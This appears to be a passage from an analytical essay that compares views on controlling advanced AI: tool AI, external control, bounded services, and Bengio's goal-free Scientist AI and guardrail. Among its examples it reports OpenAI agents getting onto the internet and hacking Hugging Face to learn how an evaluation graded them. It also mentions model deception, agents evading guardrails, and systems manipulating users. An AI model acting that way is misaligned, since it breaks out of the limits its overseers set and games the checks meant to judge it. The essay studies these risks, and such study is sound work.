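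An attempt earlier in the year involved even less human direction. Anthropic says that an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. The human mostly sent encouragement. By combining recent papers with one from 2000, Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, up from 41.6%, though it did not prove the hypothesis. Deutsch had allowed that AI might do "amazing things in the course of trying", but hundreds of failed guesses followed by checking and a better guess look a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism.

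It is less clear how new the ideas in the November proof are. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had already toyed with. His first impression was that the full proof was quite different. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give humans insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. Deutsch also puts explanation first, but his criterion is whether the program created an explanation, and it may have created one that human readers do not yet understand. He also cannot easily treat mathematics as a special case, because he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology.

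By the test he set in 2024, Deutsch was wrong about what language models could do. The result also weakens his answer to Bostrom, since a system working on one assigned goal overcame difficulties that had stopped mathematicians for 167 years. It is unclear how far this carries over to other work, because Lean rejects every invalid step and few fields have such a check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding.

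### Who chooses the problem

Deutsch's better defence is that intelligence lies in choosing a problem, so solving one is the wrong test. He made this point before the 2026 results, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him in September 2025 to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and "why it decided to work on that" (quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI ...*). Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* gives his reason, that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), where he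 includes formulating the right questions in the "true creativity" he expects of AGI.

Choosing one's own aims was already central to the 2019 essay, so this isn't just an excuse invented to save the theory. The Riemann remark fits the theory less well. The mathematics of 2026 falls short of the stricter standard. Claude wrote an account of how it had reached its earlier result, which a chess program can't do after a win, though a fluent account may not match what happened inside the model. But it was working on the Riemann hypothesis because somebody had asked it to. The closest it came to choosing a problem was producing a theorem nobody had requested, which Anthropic calls an unintended byproduct.

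Deutsch says nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because a software test fixes the right answer in advance. He compares testing for AGI to a school exam in disobedience, with extra credit for pupils who do not turn up. Hall suggested to Naval and Deutsch that a chatbot that refused to chat might be an AGI, and that its makers would throw it away as a failed program. Deutsch agreed and asked how anyone could test it.

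Deutsch's view is still open to evidence, since he accepted Altman's example. A system would count against the claim that present AI is only obedient if it took up a problem nobody had given it, explained why this mattered more than its assigned work, and dropped it when it found a better one. A sceptic could always trace the motive to the system's training, but Deutsch would have trouble using that reply. He told Patel that some of the software in human minds may be genetic, which means only that it is there at the beginning, not that it can't change. If people can make genetic aims their own, a machine could presumably do the same with aims from its training.

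Deutsch's claim about method, that training a program to meet a testable objective will never produce an AGI, is easier to check. If developers used current training methods to build a system that he would recognise as a person, the fact that a system was made by machine learning would no longer be a reason to expect it to obey. By his principles, they would also have to stop steering it with rewards, which he calls "poison" to a thinking program.

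## The view that AI is a tool controlled from outside

Deutsch thinks a general intelligence would resist control and that people should not try to control it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can keep control of AI far more advanced than today's. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay arguing this, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

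Narayanan and Kapoor look for control mainly in an AI system's surroundings, such as the access its owners give it, the law, and the defences of anyone it might harm. If those limits hold, a system can have bad aims and still be unable to do much to achieve them. People who call AI a tool often mean that it has no goals of its own, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could be a reply to the warnings even if training does sometimes give a system goals.

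### Why capability need not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, so they replace it with "capability", what a system can do, and "power", its ability to change its environment. The fear of losing control then rests on two claims, that growing capability gives AI systems more and more power and that enough power puts them beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect power to follow, so they work on alignment, getting systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

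They think this is feasible because a model does most of its good or harm only after somebody uses it. A September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, restates the argument this way. A long chain of decisions separates a new capability from its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on a system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that becomes much better at finance, for example, still can't move a company's money until the company gives it access to the accounts.

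Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to show that good aims inside the model are not enough for safety either. An attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. A marketing department could make the same request, and the model can't see the attacker's other software, which holds the information that would distinguish the two. Even a well-meaning model could therefore help with the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use the model's output, and that these defences would also help against a model with bad aims.

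Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the people who adopt AI to filter out dangerous systems. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. They consider a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that no organisation would put such a system in charge of anything important, because it would have failed at something minor first.

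This filter catches only the faults that show up in minor jobs. A good record in minor jobs is evidence about bigger jobs to the extent that the two are alike, just as a test score covers only in-domain inputs. It is even weaker evidence about a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection, and they accept that leading models had already shown some deception by 2025. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect advances in AI to help people detect it as well as enable it.

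The filter also works only if adopters suffer when a system misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had the strongest safety record and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that competition did little to make social media's recommendation algorithms safer, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm, and that regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. Their analysis excludes military AI.

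### Neither predictable nor limited to machine learning

Unlike many others who call AI a tool, Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it is predictable. In the guide they list social effects of chatbots that surprised most observers, including "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that people develop in long conversations with a flattering chatbot. They also point out that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted. They think technical progress is easier to forecast than its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions that they consider eerily accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its impact on society.

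Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever mistakes could do serious harm, partly because a system can behave in ways its makers did not expect. They describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody could know when a prediction would have been useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures give hospitals reason to be cautious with complex models. But the example also slightly weakens their argument, because hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness became clear.

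*AI as Normal Technology* applies this view to every kind of AI. The title deliberately omits the word "a" because it refers to the whole family of technologies that people call AI, and similar ones that go by other names. That includes a hand-written chess program, a chatbot and a coding agent. So someone who says that today's systems are safe because they are only machine learning can't use this argument as support. If external limits work, they should also work on systems built by other methods, and if they fail, a system won't be safe just because it was made by machine learning.

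Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but they say they do not know what comes after that. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are partly external. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

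### A risk that may turn out to be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. By misalignment they mean that an AI acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody meant any harm. They use "speculative" in a precise sense, which they illustrate with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. If nobody intervened, the real chance was either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected only the limits of the measurements, and further observations settled whether it would hit.

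They argue that an estimate of a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects that nobody can know how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove that uncertainty. They call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is zero but could find out through research. The paperclip story depends on assumptions about how developers build AI and how organisations use it, and researchers can investigate those assumptions.

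They also reject the usual way of weighing such a risk, which is to multiply its probability by the size of the harm. An insurer can base a probability on past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate one from the rules and the deck. For an AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more.

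Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm from AI wherever it comes from. Most of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, should help whether or not they are right about AI. Others would help only if AI is normal. Encouraging companies to release models openly, for example, spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now, while improving governments' readiness to change course. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan includes existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them.

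### Limits that a stronger adversary could get round

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the writer Scott Alexander and other contributors to *AI 2027*. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. They agree that external control matters, and that it might work indefinitely on AI that stayed fairly weak and did not act as an agent. For other AI, they see it as a temporary measure to use while AI is close to human level, to give people time to find something better.

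They argue that ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that would all fail against a hostile superintelligence. A company defending itself against phishing knows which software it can trust, since its spam filter isn't working against it. Its attackers have fewer resources than a state and won't use them all on one target. Hackers may evade the police for a while, but they can't abolish the laws that protect the company.

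The AI Futures Project compares controlling AI from outside with defending against espionage. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but no password will save you if the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, wants your data. Organisations that face such opponents also care about the loyalty of their own people. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. Loyalty corresponds to alignment in this analogy, which suggests that external control can't fully replace alignment.

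The analogy holds only if AI could become an opponent far more capable than the people guarding it, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it could. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why performance at these tasks should stop improving at the human level. They write that someone looking for the best possible forecasters would have picked professional pundits in 1980 but "superforecasters" by 2010, the small group of amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock found to do better.

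Narayanan and Kapoor answered this point in the guide, saying they had never claimed that human ability was fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools, so better AI helps both sides of the comparison. This is a fair correction, but it makes the argument depend on people having AI they can trust. The AI Futures Project points out that there is no defence if the defenders' AI is misaligned as well as the attackers', and in its own scenario the two sides' systems strike a deal. Control from outside may therefore still need some systems with good aims, even if the system under control doesn't have them.

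The two groups also disagree about how careful adopters are. Alexander and his colleagues wrote their reply just after the social network X had released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions. Alexander's group thinks the boldest adopters will set the pace, rather than hospitals, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading because much of doctors' use of AI is mundane, such as transcribing notes. In the survey they prefer, about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often doctors acted on AI advice without checking it, which is what matters for whether adopters keep control.

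Their answer about control in the guide was short. They wrote that the reply mostly talked past them, and they declined to go through it point by point. They repeated that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they did not address the comparison with spies. A year later they returned to safety at much greater length. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offers a middle ground between people who work on computer security and people who work on AI safety. Its main example is an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

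The incident partly fits their view, because the agents could do harm only once they had access to the outside world. But the harm happened while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents, before anyone had deployed them as a product. A developer that gives an agent tools during a test is already putting it to use. The principle that risk arises at deployment holds only if "deployment" includes such tests, and in that case the cautious hospital or bank acts too late to prevent the harm.

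### Acting before the answer is known

The AI Futures Project has two objections to the idea of speculative risk. The first is that the distinction between speculative risks and risks with a meaningful probability makes no sense. Forecasts vary widely even for nuclear war, which is supposed to have a meaningful probability. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters also disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would give any event a probability of 0% or 100%, so on this view the two kinds of risk differ only in degree.

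Disagreement about the size of a risk does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, though, because the definition depends on whether the risk might be zero. Forecasters can differ widely about the risk of nuclear war while all agreeing that it isn't zero. The asteroid is a weaker part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Its path was a fixed fact that better telescopes could reveal. But they insist that people's choices will decide what AI does to society, so whether misaligned AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. Research could show that some kinds of system are safe, but it can't measure those decisions in advance.

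The second objection is that even if the distinction made sense, it would be a mistake to set speculative risks aside. The example is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that this required many unproven assumptions and that most things usually don't change very fast. Alexander and his colleagues argue that people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for proof. They accept that other scares came to nothing, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but argue that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if there were none.

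This goes too far as a description of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want governments to fund research on the risk and prepare for shocks, and Alexander and his colleagues call them "maybe 75% allies". The two sides disagree about measures that reduce one danger by increasing another. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI companies because these often rest on harms that have not happened and burden the companies that build a tool rather than the people who misuse it. They also think restrictions gain a few months at most, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones.

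Their economic argument relies on organisations adopting new technology slowly, but they concede in the same essay that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. An agent that got out of its developer's control wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption is therefore a better reason to expect gradual change in the job market than to expect safety. Timing also matters for the asteroid comparison, because astronomers had years to look again before 2032, whereas nobody knows whether research on misalignment will give an answer before it is needed.

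### Who thinks of AI as a tool

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about beliefs of this kind. He took common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with researchers and turned them into statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For each of five statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, then the average rating in each group.

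| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
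| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found two clusters of belief among the experts. In the first, which he calls the view of AI as a "controllable tool", those who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always turn AIs off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, "uncontrollable agent", those who expected self-preservation drives to emerge tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts do not divide neatly into two camps, though. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

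Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit neatly into Field's tool cluster, because the cluster combines a belief about control with a belief about goals. Someone can expect an AI to have drives of its own and still think that people will be able to stop it. The group averages suggest that academics and safety researchers disagree more about control than about goals. Academics expected self-preservation drives almost as much as safety researchers did, but they were far more confident that people could switch an AI off.

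Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought they could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety research. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

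The sample is too small to show how common these views are among experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He also wrote to about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, so their averages are based on about ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The answers also predate the agents of 2026, which matters most for the 27% who thought existing methods could produce AGI and the 37% who expected future AIs to be tools without goals.

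## The view that the risk lies in agents, not in prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI by limiting what it can access, whether or not it acts on its own. Other researchers would rather limit what people build. They think the warnings about AI are sound but apply to agents, so a system that only answers questions could be extremely capable and still safe. The label "machine learning" doesn't reassure them, because it also covers coding agents, which they consider dangerous. The best-known proposals for keeping systems safe rely on a person who approves each plan, tasks with fixed limits, or a training method that gives the system no incentive to influence what happens.

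### Google Maps as a model

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute. As he understood the Institute's view, a general AI would maximise a utility function, a numerical score for states of the world, so somebody had to work out a "Friendly" one first. He thought switching on such an AI would still have more than a 90% chance of ending badly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design.

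Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and the program has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into accepting its first suggestion. Karnofsky described such a program as one that first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then displays that action with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but then carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate calculating from executing, they can leave out the instructions to execute.

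Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If a tool needs more data, it can output a proposal for collecting them, and people can stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once experience shows that they are safe. A tool could also improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, which would leave a better tool. Another objection was that somebody might still release an agent to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the remedy is security that stops people from launching unsafe agents.

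Karnofsky's separation partly holds for learned systems. A programmer could make the loop in a coding agent like Codex print the model's commands instead of running them. But he also assumed that the programmers know which quantity the calculation maximises. Developers of a trained model know its training objective, but the model's suggestions may tend to bring about something else. The person who approves the suggestions then has to spot a bad plan by reading it.

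### The trouble with explaining a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe.

No system can score every possible action, so it needs shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. Finding good solutions is hard even for the Rubik's Cube, where counting moves measures a solution exactly. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that outdid people at such problems would have to do much more than compare routes, because it would need to do original research and write its own programs.

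Displaying a plan so that the user can understand it is also difficult. A full explanation of why Deep Blue recommended a pawn move would be a search tree with billions of branches. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. Scoring plans partly on whether the user understands them could help, but it would also make the system optimise its effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool displays a message that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the message alone achieves the tool's goal of getting rid of the disease at the lowest cost.

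Karnofsky replied in the comments with a more precise proposal based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute the policy that AIXI would follow, print it and answer questions about it, using fixed procedures that do not maximise anything. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. He thought this would be better than developing a theory of Friendliness before anyone had a working system to test.

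Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only maximise something about its own sensory input. Nobody knows what its internal models of the world refer to, so nobody can ask it for a plan about anything beyond that input. He also doubted that a system could explain a superhuman plan without considering how people would react to different wordings.

That doubt applies to current chatbots. Developers who train a model on human ratings reward explanations that people like, so its explanations are not neutral. A system can influence what people do even if it cannot act itself.

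### Broad ability from bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether very capable AI had to be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed "comprehensive AI services". A service does one kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, delivers the result and stops. For a bigger job, people combine several services. To plan a hospital, for example, they could have one service propose designs, another estimate costs and a third look for faults, then choose a design themselves.

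Drexler argued that developers already automate parts of AI research, and that as they automate more of it, they can produce better services faster, including services that develop new services. Together, these services could eventually cover every task people want done, although no single one could do everything. AI would improve through a development process that people direct, instead of inside a machine that rewrites itself. Some services may have to act as agents, as a self-driving car does, but each would have a bounded task. Drexler thought a single agent with open-ended goals would offer customers little that services could not.

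Developers have since found that one language model can handle many kinds of tasks, without a separate system for each. Drexler's limits can still apply to how people use such a model. A company can start it afresh for every job, with a fixed budget and only the files it needs. But a bounded task can still have unbounded effects. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were only supposed to complete an evaluation.

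### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove goals from the system itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such scenarios. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is intelligent but has no goals, and its only output is a probability.

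They call a system goal-directed if it has a preference that the evidence does not dictate. A classifier that only learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that puts double weight on one class does. By this test, a spam filter that treats losing a legitimate message as worse than letting spam through is slightly goal-directed, so the term covers preferences much milder than a desire for power.

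Scientist AI has two main parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observed data and gives each a probability. Under Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the theory's prior, its probability before the data, times the probability of the data if the theory is true. Shorter theories have higher priors. Each extra bit of description halves the prior, so a theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe an agent with a hidden agenda starts out 1,024 times less likely.

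The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It averages over the theories:

probability of the answer = sum over all theories of (probability of the theory × probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Suppose an agent at a waterworks proposes a new pump setting, and two theories fit the records. One has a probability of 80% and implies a 0.1% chance of contaminating the water. The other has a probability of 20% and implies a 30% chance. The average chance of contamination, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 6%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate the chance at only 0.1%.

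Exact averaging over all theories is impossible in practice, so a neural network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer as well as more accurate.

The system also has to learn from human text without imitating the people who wrote it, so it treats "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Flat Earth Society page that describes the Earth as constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the Society made this claim in 2025, and the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Likewise, the system would treat a text full of threats or ambitions as evidence about its author instead of a pattern to continue.

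### How it would check an action

Bengio and colleagues see Scientist AI as a research assistant, a help in designing safer superintelligent AI, and a guardrail for agents that other people build. As a guardrail, it would check each action before the agent could carry it out:

1. It generates the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since a rule such as "do not endanger the public" can mean several things.
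2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule under at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the new pump setting. Bengio and colleagues recommend a more cautious threshold when the estimate itself is uncertain. The guardrail should also reject questions with contradictory premises. Calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the premise, which is zero if the premise is impossible. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and a hidden agenda could determine which answer is given. They also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could evade it.

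The 2026 design has a more exact rule, which also applies to the system's own answers. The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk by more than a set amount. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is the same scale as the total z in the spam filter. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, and so does one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.02%. The rule works only where silence is safe, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other situations need a separate analysis.

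### The theorem of 2026

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop these ideas, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), he describes most of today's AI as "trained to act like us, to imitate, to please".

LawZero's main result of 2026 is a theorem about a training method that avoids this. The method is "consequence-invariant", meaning that training never rewards the system for what happens when people use its answers. Developers train the system on a fixed dataset and may not choose between versions by how well they performed in use. The system, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not push it to favour any of those effects.

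The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and define R as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

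The proof is short, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. C should be small because nothing directly steers training towards dangerous Predictors when it doesn't reward consequences. R should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

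They point out that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the case for a small R is much weaker. A single systematic error, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. Nobody can calculate C or R directly yet, though researchers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors.

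Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem and leave testing to future work. They specify what the program that separates claims from facts must do, but do not provide a finished algorithm for it. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the AI as something researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, were building.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a system that never acts can change events, because people act on its answers. Suppose it publishes a 90% probability that a bank will fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. If it publishes 5% instead, they leave their money where it is and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues concede that a pure predictor might in effect choose between such self-fulfilling forecasts. They also warn that a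 system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable.

In 2025 they proposed asking about an imaginary world where the forecast has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. This removes the choice, but the bank's real depositors would still read the forecast, so it could be wrong about them.

In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast. A hand-written program, the Scaffold, chooses among the forecasts that would come true if published, using written criteria that people can inspect. It might choose the one with the lowest probability of harm, which here would presumably keep the bank open. If no forecast would come true, it can choose the one that comes closest. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm. The complete system would be steering events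 for a purpose, although its operators would have chosen that purpose.

The same design partly answers Yudkowsky's example of the patient. Training would not have favoured the fatal answer for its effect, and the guardrail would withhold that answer, but only if it correctly predicted the suicide and its designers had included such deaths in their definition of harm.

### Putting the predictor in a loop

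Anyone with access to a good predictor can turn it into an agent, and could even do so by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop much like the one in a coding agent, in which a program repeatedly queries the predictor for what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, then carries out the answers.

Their remedy is to have a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers for danger, backed by security around the system and by laws and treaties. They accept that technical measures alone will not be enough. The theorem covers only danger that arises in the Predictor itself, so it does not help here either. The safety of agents built on the Predictor is left to future work.

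Still, such an agent would be easier to inspect if it were built on a predictor without goals, because the agent's goal would be written in the loop or in the user's request. With an ordinary language model, an inspector would also have to check whether training had given the model its own goals.

### Why builders choose agents anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes an economic argument and one about learning. The economic argument is that having a person approve every suggestion is slow and expensive, so companies will drop the approval once the suggestions are good enough. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2012. A computer reallocates memory without its user's approval, and a trading program that places orders within microseconds cannot wait for a person to approve them.

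Gwern argues that a system that acts can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to give more time. It should therefore learn more from the same resources than a system that just takes what people give it. If so, even developers who only want a more intelligent tool have a reason to let it make decisions.

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how much builders would now give up by avoiding agents. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in an October 2025 paper of the same name, for which they gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation. The score is the share of projects in which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent in that paper scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026),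 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The index counts only finished work, and a tool that advised a freelancer would leave most of that work to the freelancer. A company that refused to build agents gave up the ability to complete about one in 40 such projects in 2025 and about two in five a year later. That makes Gwern's economic argument much stronger, though the index measures quality rather than revenue and does not compare agents with professionals who use AI tools. The index also does not show whether agents are safe. The judges grade the finished product, so an agent that ignored a client's restrictions while working could get the same score as one that respected them.

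Drexler's framework offers a reply to both of Gwern's arguments. Bounded services can do paid work without a person approving every step. Developers can also let systems learn by acting during development, then sell a service that no longer learns.

In reply to the argument about learning, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI can propose useful experiments without aiming for any particular result. It would favour the experiments likely to most reduce its uncertainty about the competing theories, and humans could carry them out. This would suit scientific research, but it would still need the human labour that Gwern expects companies to cut.

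They largely agree with Gwern on economics. They write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can end the race. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits. Until then, their guardrail is a smaller sacrifice for companies than giving up agents. It adds computing costs to every action because it has to be as capable as the agent it checks, but companies that would not pay a person to review each step might accept that.

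## Whether training gives systems goals of their own

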